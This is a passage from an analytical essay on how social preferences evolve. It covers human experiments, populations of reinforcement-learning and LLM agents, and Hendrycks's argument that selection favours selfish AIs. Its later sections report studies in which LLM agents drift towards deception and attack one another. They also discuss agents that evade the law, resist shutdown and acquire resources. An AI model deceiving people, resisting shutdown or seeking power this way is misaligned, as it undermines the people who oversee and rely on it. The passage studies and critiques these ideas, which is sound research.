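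Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let a related trait evolve, a learner's sensitivity to payoff differences (β). Their agents repeatedly play a game with two actions and occasionally consider switching, which they do with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where g is the payoff gain from switching. At β = 0 an agent ignores payoffs and switches with probability 1/2, while at a very high β it nearly always chooses the more profitable action.

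In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity rose without limit. More sensitive learners defected more reliably and earned more than their partners, while the population's average payoff fell. But in many snowdrift games, sensitivity stopped rising at a moderate level. In one of these games, an agent earns 1.5 by defecting while its partner cooperates and 0.1 by cooperating while its partner defects. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 1, and mutual defection gives them nothing. When an agent with a β of 2 is earning 0.1 and considers switching, it starts defecting 45 per cent of the time, even though this lowers its payoff to zero. A more sensitive partner soon responds by cooperating, and the first agent then earns 1.5. When it considers switching from this position, it does so only 27 per cent of the time, because it would lose more by switching.

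The noisy learner thus gains in the same way as an agent visibly committed to hawk: its responsive partner gives way. The partner needs to observe only the learner's actions, not its preferences. Couto and colleagues obtain this result without reducing sensitive learners' payoffs to account for extra thought. They also found that in some stag hunts the population split into highly sensitive learners and others that chose almost at random, after which average payoffs rose.

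## What experiments with people show

Laboratory experiments can test whether people have motives other than their own gain and whether they can recognize each other's motives. These models assume the first, and only those with visible motives also assume the second.

Fehr and Henrich summarize evidence that many people repay gifts and punish breaches of fairness norms, even in anonymous one-off encounters with unrelated strangers. The motive for this non-selfish behaviour is harder to identify, because altruism, reciprocity, a dislike of inequality and moral principle often lead to the same choice.

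### Six motives in one game

In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) compared six possible motives using the choices of 96 students in Zürich. In this game, one player moves first, and the other sees that move before responding. If both cooperate, each earns 30, and if both defect, each earns 10. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 5. Every student chose a first move and a response to each possible first move by a partner. They also estimated how often others would cooperate in each case.

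When moving second, 47 per cent of participants always defected, 38 per cent copied the first mover, 9 per cent always cooperated and 6 per cent did the opposite of the first mover.

The students who copied the first mover can't have had a fixed altruism weight α. Repaying cooperation lowers the second mover's payoff by 20 and raises the first mover's by 25, so it is worthwhile only if α is at least 4/5. Cooperating after a defection lowers the second mover's payoff by 5 and raises the first mover's by 40, so an α of 1/8 is enough. Anyone altruistic enough to repay cooperation would therefore also cooperate after a defection.

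The table shows how well each motive did when the weights could differ between students with different second-mover strategies. Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs, especially when behind. Conditional welfare means caring about a partner's payoff, but less when behind. The reciprocity model adds a lower or negative weight on the payoff of a partner who has defected.

| Motive | Students whose choices fit | Score | BIC |
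|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Altruism with a fixed weight | 40% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Inequity aversion | 53% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Conditional welfare | 76% | 0.26 | 208 |
| Reciprocity | 76% | 0.26 | 218 |
| *Homo moralis* | 70% | 0.33 | 289 |

Some motives are compatible with almost any observation, so the score subtracts the share of possible observations that a motive would allow from the share of students it fits. The BIC comes from a separate analysis that allows for random variation in choices. It penalizes extra parameters, and a lower value is better. *Homo moralis*, which partly judges an action by what would happen if others did the same, has the best score but the fourth-best BIC. Selfishness and fixed altruism do worst on both measures.

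When Miettinen and colleagues assumed that all the students had the same preference weights, the best estimates of both the altruism weight and the degree of morality, κ, were zero. Most students defected after a defection, so a model of the average student can give little weight to either motive.

*Homo moralis* also needs a very high κ to explain why anyone would repay cooperation in this game. Repaying it lowers a player's payoff by 20 as second mover, or 10 on average over the two roles. If both players repaid cooperation, they would each earn 30, compared with an average of 27.5 if both exploited it, so the moral benefit is only 2.5. The benefit makes up for the loss only if κ is at least 4/5. But people might repay cooperation for several reasons at once, in which case each motive could be much weaker.

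### Estimating several motives together

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, allowed for such combinations. At Tilburg University, 136 people played 18 games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, with varying payoffs. They made choices for both roles and stated what they expected others to do. The researchers then estimated the weights in a utility function with four parts:

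(1 − κ) × own payoff − b × amount behind − a × amount ahead + κ × own payoff if the partner used the same strategy

Here b measures how much a person dislikes earning less than their partner, and a measures how much they dislike earning more. All amounts are expected values based on the person's stated beliefs.

The moral term can make people respond to payoffs that they don't expect to receive. Suppose a first mover can either invest or leave both players with 30. After an investment, the second mover can give back, so that both earn R, or keep 90 and leave the first mover with 10. A first mover who is certain that the second will keep the money expects to lose 20 by investing, whatever R is, so R won't affect their choice if they care only about actual payoffs.

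A moralist who would give the money back also considers what would happen if both players invested and gave back. Investing would then raise their payoff by R − 30 in both roles, while the actual loss of 20 occurs only when they move first. They therefore invest if 2κ(R − 30) is at least 20(1 − κ). If κ = 1/4 and they don't mind being behind, they invest when R is 70 but not when it is 50.

Van Leeuwen and Alger's main results cover 112 people and exclude 24 whose estimates were extreme. Assuming that everyone had the same preferences, the best estimates were b = 0.16, a = 0.24 and κ = 0.10. Leaving the moral term aside, the typical participant was altruistic when ahead, with an altruism weight of about 0.36, and spiteful when behind, with a weight of about −0.15.

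Dividing people into types improved the fit considerably. The table gives the estimates for two types and for three.

| Type | Share | b (behind) | a (ahead) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types: first | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Two types: second | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Three types: first | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Three types: second | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Three types: third | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

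No purely selfish type appears, and κ is close to 0.1 for nearly every type. This is far below the 4/5 that *Homo moralis* needs in the Zürich game, because a dislike of being ahead now explains much of the cooperation. In that game, a person with κ = 0.1 would repay cooperation if a were at least 0.39.

### How firm the estimates are

The evidence for a moral motive is weaker when the aim is to predict new choices. Van Leeuwen and Alger predicted each person's strategy in one game from their choices in the other 17. Random guessing would be right 21 per cent of the time. Selfishness predicted 48.8 per cent of strategies correctly, and a and b together predicted 55.2 per cent. Adding κ raised this to only 55.5 per cent, while adding reciprocity instead raised it to 59.1 per cent.

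Estimates for individuals were similar. For 21 of the 112 people, the model with the best BIC included κ, and for 77 it included a dislike of being ahead. Another 21 people were best described as selfish, although 18 games may be too few to reveal a weak motive in one person.

The results also depend on assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. The main estimates treat people as indifferent to risk, but 83 per cent chose cautiously in a separate lottery task. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed logarithmic utility, a form of risk aversion, the model fitted better and κ rose to about 0.2. The typical dislike of being ahead disappeared, and about 41 per cent of people seemed to enjoy it. Under this assumption, including κ also substantially improved predictions in the models with one or two types.

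Caution can look like fairness, as it could in one of the ultimatum games. A proposer could split 100 evenly or keep 85 and offer 15, and if the responder refused, both players got 10. Responders accepted the unequal offer 81 per cent of the time, so it earned proposers an average of 71. Yet 60 per cent of proposers chose the even split. Participants expected, on average, that 72 per cent of responders would accept the unequal offer, which would still have made it worth an average of 64. But a selfish person with this belief and logarithmic utility would value the gamble the same as a certain 47, and so would choose the even split, which paid 50.

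Van Leeuwen and Alger also found the signs of the reciprocity estimates counter-intuitive. When they assumed that participants were indifferent to risk, one type seemed to mind being behind *less* if the partner had behaved badly. This pattern was weaker when they allowed for risk aversion.

### Can people tell who will cooperate?

The participants in Zürich and Tilburg never met their partners, so these experiments don't show whether motives are visible to others. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan studied this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Groups of three strangers talked for half an hour, then played a prisoner's dilemma with each other and predicted what each partner would do.

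About 74 per cent of choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right 81 per cent of the time, and predictions of defection were right 57 per cent of the time, more than twice the 26 per cent expected from random guesses of defection. But these figures imply that about 76 per cent of all predictions were correct, only slightly more than the 74 per cent that someone would have got right by always predicting cooperation.

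The figures also imply that players foresaw about 40 per cent of defections and mistook about 11 per cent of cooperative choices for defections. That accuracy would be too low to protect honesty in the earlier trust game, where a trustee earns 1 without trust, 2 for rewarding it and 3 for exploiting it. Honest trustees would earn 1.89 on average and dishonest ones 2.19, because dishonest trustees would still be trusted about 60 per cent of the time. Honest trustees would do better only if exploiting trust earned less than about 2.5. But some of the weak altruism that evolves in the complements game survives even if partners see each other's motives only occasionally.

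Later experiments had mixed results. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013), Joseph Manson, Matthew Gervais and Michelle Kline had students talk in groups of three without knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. They reported that the students could not predict each other's choices better than chance. But Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay found in *We Can See Inside* (2016) that people could make accurate predictions after meeting face to face if they had known about the game beforehand.

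One possible explanation is that people are better at judging what someone intends to do in a particular game than at judging their general character. If so, the experiments give less support to theories in which a lasting preference is visible across many encounters.

Some of the apparent accuracy may come from people projecting their own behaviour onto others rather than reading them. In Zürich, students who repaid cooperation expected 67 per cent of others to do so, while those who always defected expected 35 per cent. If a conversation leads a group's members to behave alike, people who expect others to act as they do will predict better than chance.

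Even a reliable result would show only how well people can detect motives now. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* raises the possibility of an evolutionary arms race between mindreading and manipulation, which could end with neither gaining an advantage. People might then detect motives only slightly better than chance, despite a long history of selection for that ability.

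### Testing the link with games and assortment

The theory also predicts that if motives are visible, people whose ancestors mostly faced strategic complements will be more altruistic. If motives are hidden, it predicts that κ will match the degree of assortment.

The Tilburg games include both complements and substitutes, but they don't test the first prediction. Cooperation is a complement if a player gives up less by cooperating when the partner also cooperates. Two of the six prisoner's dilemmas would meet this definition if they were played simultaneously. Second movers reciprocated cooperation 40 and 50 per cent of the time in those two games, compared with 15 to 31 per cent in the other four. But because the same people played all six games, and mutual cooperation also earned the most in those two, the difference shows how people respond to payoffs rather than how different conditions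 shaped their motives.

The estimates also can't show whether people have different motives in different kinds of games, because van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that each person's weights were the same in all 18 games. There is some reason to doubt this assumption, since Miettinen and colleagues cite evidence that individuals' choices across several games don't fit a single inequity-averse preference if those individuals have correct beliefs about others.

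The experiment itself may also have encouraged moral reasoning. Participants in Tilburg chose their actions before learning their role, and van Leeuwen and Alger note that such uncertainty made people less selfish in an earlier experiment. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, ask whether this uncertainty brings out Kantian morality.

Van Leeuwen and Alger see their results as consistent with an evolutionary theory that predicts a mixture of self-interest, morality and either altruism or spite. But a prediction that allows both altruism and spite is difficult to contradict with data from one group of participants. A better test would compare populations with different histories. Van Leeuwen and Alger suggest looking at migration and conflict between groups, both of which should affect the balance between these motives.

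### From present motives to past selection

Even accurate estimates of people's motives would fit several evolutionary explanations. In the complements game, for example, an altruism weight of 1/3 is stable when motives are visible and meetings are random, but also when motives are hidden and the assortment index is 1/3. Finding this weight in a laboratory would not show which set of conditions had produced it.

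Cooperation in one-off games might also be a side effect of selection in repeated ones. In Harris's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each per round, for an average total of 20 each if there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round. Defecting on a partner who then stops cooperating earns a total of 3. A person who is 90 per cent sure that they will never meet their partner again would still average 3.8 by cooperating, compared with 3 by defecting. Selection could therefore favour a tendency to cooperate even when an encounter seems to be one-off.

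Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, rejects this explanation and emphasizes the benefits of a "norm psychology", a disposition to learn and follow the norms of one's society. On this view, people may have evolved an ability to acquire motives rather than the motives themselves, which vary between cultures.

The indirect evolutionary approach can apply to motives people learn from their culture, because it allows preferences to spread by imitation. But it requires the preferences of more successful people to spread faster, and parents, schools and laws can also teach fairness to people who gain nothing from it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to track how motives and success change together over time. The Zürich and Tilburg experiments each measured people's motives only once.

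## Experiments with populations of artificial agents

With artificial agents, unlike with people, researchers can set the starting motives, decide who meets whom and watch which types spread. In some studies agents inherit a reward function, and in others a written instruction, a strategy or a whole model. Most of these studies show selection on behaviour rather than on motives. An experiment can show selection on motives only if its agents inherit their goals and work out for themselves how to achieve them.

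### Reward functions that evolve

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) let the reward evolve slowly while agents learned quickly, as in theoretical models with two time scales. The agents collected apples, and their fitness was the number of apples minus any penalties. Each agent could also have a reward network, a tiny neural network that gave it extra reward depending on how well each player had recently done. This meant an agent could come to value or dislike other agents' success.

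The researchers drew groups of five from a population of 50 to play one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clean a polluted water source, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where others remain nearby, so picking too fast ruins the field for everyone. After at least four million steps of learning, copies of the more successful agents' reward networks, with small random changes, began to replace those of the less successful agents. The less successful agents also inherited the successful agents' learned behaviour.

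| What agents had | Who met whom | Result in Cleanup | Result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward network | Random groups | No apples | About 400 apples |
| No reward network | Similarly cooperative agents | No better | No better |
| Their own reward network | Random groups | No better | Moderately better |
| Their own reward network | Similarly cooperative agents | Very good | Very good |
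| One network for the whole group | Random groups | Very good | Very good |

In random groups, agents' own reward networks tended to evolve to be selfish. Agents could see how much reward others received but not what others valued, so this result agrees with the theory for hidden motives and random meetings. Grouping agents by their recent cooperativeness solved both dilemmas, but only for agents with reward networks. Agents without reward networks also inherited behaviour, so the inherited motive seems to have made the difference.

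When all five members of a group used the same network, it was matched only with copies of itself, like the clones with an assortment index of 1. Wang and colleagues, inspired by theories of group selection, scored the network by the group's total. But the members' average score would have ranked the networks in the same order, so the matching alone could explain the result.

The evolved motives differed between the games. In Cleanup, finding other agents' rewards rewarding seemed to be enough, while Harvest produced a more complex network. It is hard to tell how repeatable this difference is, because the published error bars show variation between agents in a population, not between separate evolutionary runs.

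In more recent work, researchers often design the motive by hand. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with a concern for fairness and reports high performance in public goods dilemmas. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) addresses the practical problem that an agent with such motives normally has to observe everyone else's rewards. These designs may help a group, but they don't show that the motive would survive competition with selfish ones.

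### Strategies passed on in words

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can follow strategies written in ordinary language, and these strategies can also be inherited. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve copies of a model play the Donor Game. In each of twelve rounds, the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair can give some of its units to the other, which receives double the amount given. No agent meets the same partner twice. The donor sees what the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before, and so on for up to three rounds.

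After each generation, the six agents with the most units stayed. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote modified versions for themselves. The experiment ran for ten generations and was repeated five times for each of three models. Donations rose substantially in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only slightly with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cooperation declined in all five runs with GPT-4o.

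The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50 to 54 per cent, and the other two with 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only if initial donations are high enough, though five runs are too few to establish this.

Every agent was instructed to finish with as many units as possible, so the experiment compares strategies rather than motives. One Claude agent in the tenth generation planned to donate 62 per cent at first, then base later donations mainly on what the recipient had last given, and give less to anyone who had donated under 24 per cent. A selfish agent could adopt this plan to protect its reputation.

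It is also uncertain how much of the change came from selection. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Each model may have tended to edit strategies in a particular direction, regardless of which agents survived.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the question. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable agents' prompts.

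Agents earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market they also lost 500 for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1. The neutral condition had no money, and each round the researchers replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

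| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, about half as much as in the market that penalized errors. The neutral rise wasn't statistically significant, but without the control one might have credited selection with the whole improvement in that market.

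In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed because the prompts that used fewer tokens, often by forbidding any reasoning, also stopped the model from working through the sum. Nobody gained from the wrong answers themselves. The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and never dealt with each other. Selection could therefore favour higher-earning prompts without any agent wanting to earn more.

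Competition can also change agents' behaviour without selection in a population. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents compete for contracts, and each revises its strategy based only on its own earlier ones. Across 50 scenarios and six LLM agents, they drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could still work. The study attributes this to deceptive strategies transferring better between tasks.

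*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) compares a setting in which agents have to fight for survival with one in which they all survive but compete to reproduce. Attacks disappeared entirely in the second setting. The study attributes the agents' behaviour to the trained model's response to a description of its world, so the attacks could have stopped without aggressive types dying out.

### Tournaments between models

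Selection can also act on whole models. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most began with two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every agent played every other agent, and the LLMs could see the current match's past moves and its chance of ending after each round. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player earned 0. After each of the first four phases, strategies with higher scores per move gained copies and those with lower scores lost them.

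The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did over the five phases.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Copies of Gemini | Copies of GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 2 → 16 | 2 → 0 |

With these payoffs, a selfish agent whose partner never forgives a defection benefits from defecting only if the chance of the match ending is above 50 per cent. Gemini's sharp change of behaviour is therefore to be expected of a selfish agent. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more when matches were shortest, and it had died out by the third phase.

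Its cooperation is hard to interpret as evidence of a motive, because both models were told to maximize their own score. An altruist with a weight above 2/3 would always cooperate in a single round of this game, but so would a model that misjudged the effect of short matches or had learned to cooperate in anything resembling a prisoner's dilemma.

The researchers ran each of these conditions only once, and the tournament's rounding rule hid small differences. Before a final adjustment to the population size, a strategy with two copies stayed at two unless its score was at least 12 per cent above the average or 13 per cent below it. The unchanged numbers at 25 per cent therefore don't show that the strategies were equally successful.

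Payne and Alloui-Cros included Claude 3 Haiku in another tournament, in which each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. All three LLMs cooperated more than 92 per cent of the time. Each began with four copies, and by the end there were six of Gemini, five of Claude and three of GPT-4o mini. Claude was at least as cooperative as GPT-4o mini, so a high rate of cooperation alone does not explain GPT-4o mini's decline.

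Other researchers have had LLMs write strategies in advance, translated these into code and let the code compete. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) does this with aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. Selection follows a Moran process, in which individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce and each new copy replaces a random member of the population. In populations of twelve, a bias towards cooperation persisted across newer LLMs.

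*Not a Monolith* (2026) applies a similar method to models from four Chinese labs and finds that the results differ between labs. It tests populations that start with four agents of each kind, or with eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind. Some versions also reverse 10 per cent of moves at random. Chance matters a great deal in a population of twelve. Even if payoffs made no difference, a type that starts with four agents would take over the population in a third of runs, and one that starts with two would do so in a sixth.

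Larger populations may behave differently. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models people who copy the assistants and instructions chosen by more successful people. The instructions include whether the assistant should be selfish or serve the collective good. Some choices keep changing at random, so no choice takes over permanently and the population fluctuates around a typical mix.

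*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, a larger study, found that newer models made group outcomes worse. It is unclear whether the difference comes from population size or from how selection works. The relative advantage of spite in small populations can't explain it, because that would make the population of twelve less cooperative.

### Programs that read each other's code

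Programs that receive each other's source code before choosing an action come close to the theory's case of visible motives. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such programs can sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. For example, if both players use a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, neither gains by switching to a program that defects.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studied more flexible programs that search for mathematical proofs about their opponents. One of these, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

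Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each must prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Their code guarantees that if such a proof exists, both will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a proof of this guarantee is enough to prove that they cooperate. Because the copies can only search for proofs of limited length, the result relies on a version of the theorem for such proofs.

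The table shows what five of the eight programs in the main experiment earn against each other. TitForTatBot cooperates with the programs that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. OBot cooperates only with the unconditional cooperator.

| Program | With unconditional cooperator | With unconditional defector | With TitForTatBot | With OBot | With DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
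| Unconditional defector | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Duclaux and colleagues simulated selection from many random starting mixes of programs. Programs met at random, and those with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DupocBot survived, but in most it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and TitForTatBot.

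Unconditional cooperators, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all earn a payoff of 2 from each other, so selection favors none of them over the others, but their cooperation depends on DupocBot. Unconditional defectors can invade if unconditional cooperators make up more than 2/3 of the population, and OBot can invade if TitForTatBot is more than twice as common as DupocBot. Both invaders can be kept out only if DupocBot makes up at least 1/9 of the population. If its share fell below that by chance, cooperation could break down.

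In a library of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also gave programs only partial information about their opponents. Cooperation generally increased with more information, except in narrow ranges where programs knew very little.

These programs have no preferences, so selection here acts on fixed rules. DupocBot still behaves much like the wary cooperators in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, who cooperate only with a partner that is certain to cooperate.

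Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had LLMs write the programs. Their agents all used the model Kimi K2 and had one of three goals: to maximize their payoff, to do so while avoiding deception and exploitation, or to use deception where it helped. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote programs that played ten rounds of a game. The programs could read each other's code, and the agents could revise them after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of goals.

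They then used the average payoffs to calculate which goals would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable, so the outcome would depend on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and lose 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour, pure payoff maximizers always took over.

The programs relied on reading code mainly in the first stage, and then mostly responded to what had happened before. Seeing the code also doesn't guarantee understanding it. In a separate test, Kimi K2 had to predict whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. When the names in the code were scrambled, its accuracy was at most 83 per cent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which reinforcement learners that could inspect each other failed to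 reach cooperative equilibria.

### Cooperative instructions and cooperative motives

The three goals in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment are closer to competing motives than the strategies in the other LLM studies are. But opponents saw an agent's program, not its goal, and no agent actually reproduced. The calculation also assumes that agents with a given goal would keep earning the same average payoffs as the population changed.

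The effect of an instruction to cooperate depends on the model that receives it, so the instruction is not a stable preference. In all three games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Gemini's strategies for serving the collective good were less cooperative than those of Claude and GPT. In the theory, by contrast, an altruism weight of 1/3 means the same thing for every agent that holds it. An instruction to cooperate may therefore spread because a particular model interprets it in a profitable way.

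Another problem is that the text LLMs learn from often discusses the repeated prisoner's dilemma and strategies such as tit for tat. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that varying the length of matches makes memorized answers less useful, but the effect of match length is also a standard topic in game theory. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the cooperative goal was stable in the prisoner's dilemma but died out in the less familiar Coin Game. The difference could be due to familiarity, or to a reciprocating program being harder to write for a game played on a grid.

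The LLM studies also cover few generations, and the models in the 2024 and 2025 experiments are now out of date. In most of the studies' games, agents only choose between two actions or pick a single amount, so they have little opportunity to discover new ways to exploit or protect a partner.

Training may produce more consistent motives than prompting. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains LLM agents on choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma that maximize either a selfish utility or that of *Homo moralis*. The researchers choose these motives rather than letting them evolve through selection. To test whether the degree of morality evolves to match the assortment index, researchers would have to let models with different degrees of morality compete, and vary how often each is matched with models of the same degree.

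## Does selection among AI agents favour pure power-seekers?

Most of the experiments with artificial agents did not let motives compete, so the expectation that selection will produce power-seeking AI is based mainly on theory. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but others will build less altruistic agents that outcompete the altruistic ones.

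To support the first premise, Hendrycks cites the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new systems on old ones, and users adopt some systems more than others. A generation could also take minutes instead of decades.

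The second premise is that constraints put an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it also has some illegal options. It may seldom use them, but it does better whenever one is profitable. Hendrycks expects similar advantages for agents that are hard to switch off and for agents that acquire resources, since resources help them do their owners' work and so encourage wider adoption.

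"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an agent's information at the expense of others, regardless of what the agent wants. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless has behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it doesn't know what a person is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and uses the word for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

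In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a similar process among human minds running on computers. Some of these minds still enjoy art, games and friendship for their own sake. Others work without pause, or hand over each mental function to whichever specialist performs it best. If the second group is more productive, it gradually gains nearly all the resources. Bostrom claims only that past evolution gives us little reason to be confident that this won't happen.

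### How strong selection would be

Hendrycks's appendix gives a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which adds that offspring must retain variation "without developmental bias". This roughly means that copying doesn't itself push a trait in one direction. AI development may not meet this requirement. In the control condition of Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, for example, prompts may have improved through rewriting alone. Developers also push traits in particular directions on purpose. Godfrey-Smith's conditions are sufficient for natural selection but not necessary, so selection can still occur when there is developmental bias, but the result depends on whether selection is stronger than the bias.

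Hendrycks replies that developers' choices are a product of competition. A company that picks the most competitive system is doing what natural selection would have done, so he sees little use in distinguishing natural from artificial selection. This is a good reply where companies have no room to choose. But it also implies that customers, regulators and courts help determine which AIs are fit. Hendrycks lists both being useful to the user and merely appearing useful among the traits that help an AI spread.

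### Wanting power and gaining it

Selection favours agents that gain power. This is true almost by definition if power means the money, computing capacity or copies that determine which agents spread. Even in the complements game, altruists take over only because they earn more than selfish agents.

Selection among AI agents doesn't necessarily favour pure power-seekers, whose only final goal is their own power. It would favour them only if they gained more power than agents with other goals. The theory of preference evolution shows that they may not when an agent's motives change how others treat it.

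Most of Hendrycks's argument is about behaviour, but he also predicts that motives will converge, which he calls fitness convergence. He argues that if AIs can edit their own values, those that value anything besides fitness will lose to those that put fitness first. Bostrom's term for the winners, "fitness-maximizers", could mean either agents that achieve the highest fitness, which win by definition, or agents that want to achieve it, which may not win.

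An AI that valued only its own power might have a reason to change its values. In the complements game, a selfish agent among other selfish agents would earn more if it visibly made itself slightly altruistic. It would have to give up the option of secretly changing back, because otherwise its partner would have no reason to work harder. The ability to edit values could therefore lead AIs away from pure power-seeking, provided other agents can check the edit and rely on it.

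Hendrycks himself notes that hoarding power can reduce an agent's fitness. An agent that keeps everything for itself may not survive, while one that gives up some of its resources to create other agents gains allies. It may even do best to sacrifice itself for them. Such an agent could reasonably be called a power-seeker on behalf of its lineage, but it would care about others of its kind and would behave differently from an agent that cared only about itself.

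The case that selection favours pure power-seekers is stronger when other motives use up resources. Suppose two AI agents start with equal resources, which grow by 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 1 per cent of its holdings each year on something it values for its own sake. After 69 years the second agent has about 360 times what it started with, but only half as much as the first. After 459 years it has a hundredth as much as the first. Bostrom counts this as being outcompeted, even if nobody takes anything from the second agent.

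However, this example rewards saving, and agents can save for many reasons. An agent that wanted to build something in the distant future would also reinvest everything until then. Selection cannot distinguish this agent from a pure power-seeker while the two behave alike, so the agent would begin to fall behind only when it started to build.

### Goals that owners choose

An agent that wants power can also keep its own values and delegate to an agent with different ones. Companies do this when they hire managers, and could do it by choosing their AI agents' goals. Fershtman and Judd modelled such choices in 1987, and Alger and Weibull compare their model with preference evolution.

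Two firms sell the same product. If one produces x and the other produces y, the first firm's profit is

(b − x − y)x − cx

where b measures demand and c is the cost of each unit. With b = 7 and c = 2, two managers who maximize profit each produce 1.67 and earn 2.78. (Apart from the letters, this is the running example with m = 5 and k = −1, at the edge of the range considered so far.)

Now let each owner tell their manager to maximize γ times profit plus (1 − γ) times sales revenue. Costs reduce profit but not revenue, so the manager acts as if each unit cost γc instead of c. With γ = 1/2, the apparent cost is 1, and the manager produces more. A rival that knows this produces less.

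| Firm's goal | Rival's goal | Firm produces | Firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| Half profit, half sales | Profit | 2.33 | 3.11 |
| Profit | Half profit, half sales | 1.33 | 1.78 |
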